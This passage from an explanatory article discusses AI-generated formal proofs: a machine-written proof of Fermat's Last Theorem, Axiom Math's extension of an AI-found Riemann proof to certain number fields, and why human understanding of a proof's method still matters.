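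Mathematicians can use a theorem if they know only its statement, but they need access to the argument to extend its method. They rarely need Fermat's Last Theorem itself, but they do use the methods that Wiles developed to prove it, which others had extended to a much larger class of equations by 2001. Anthropic says that its 13-million-line formal proof of the theorem contains about 533,000 supporting lemmas that are local to the proof files. It also says that most of the code is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib's maintainers would accept. Other projects can cite the final theorem, but building on the intermediate steps would be much harder.

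On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method of the Riemann proof to the Dedekind zeta functions of "totally real" and "CM" number fields. A number field is a number system made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. Adding √2 gives a totally real field, and adding √−1 gives a CM field. Root.cz reports that an independent check the next day found that the code compiles and relies on exactly three declared axioms, each standing for a published theorem. Somebody still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems.

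If the extension holds up, a proof that no person fully understood became the basis of a new result within nine days. The extension would still leave out many useful cases, such as the fields needed for Christopher Hooley's theorem on repeating decimals, which are neither totally real nor CM. A mathematician who understood why the method works for the two kinds of field that Axiom Math covers could judge whether it might work for Hooley's fields, and would know which step to check first if an AI system claimed to have proved that it does.

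That kind of knowledge is about how widely the proof's method applies, not how often the system that found it succeeds. Even a complete explanation of the Riemann proof wouldn't reveal how many other problems Claude had tried and failed to solve.
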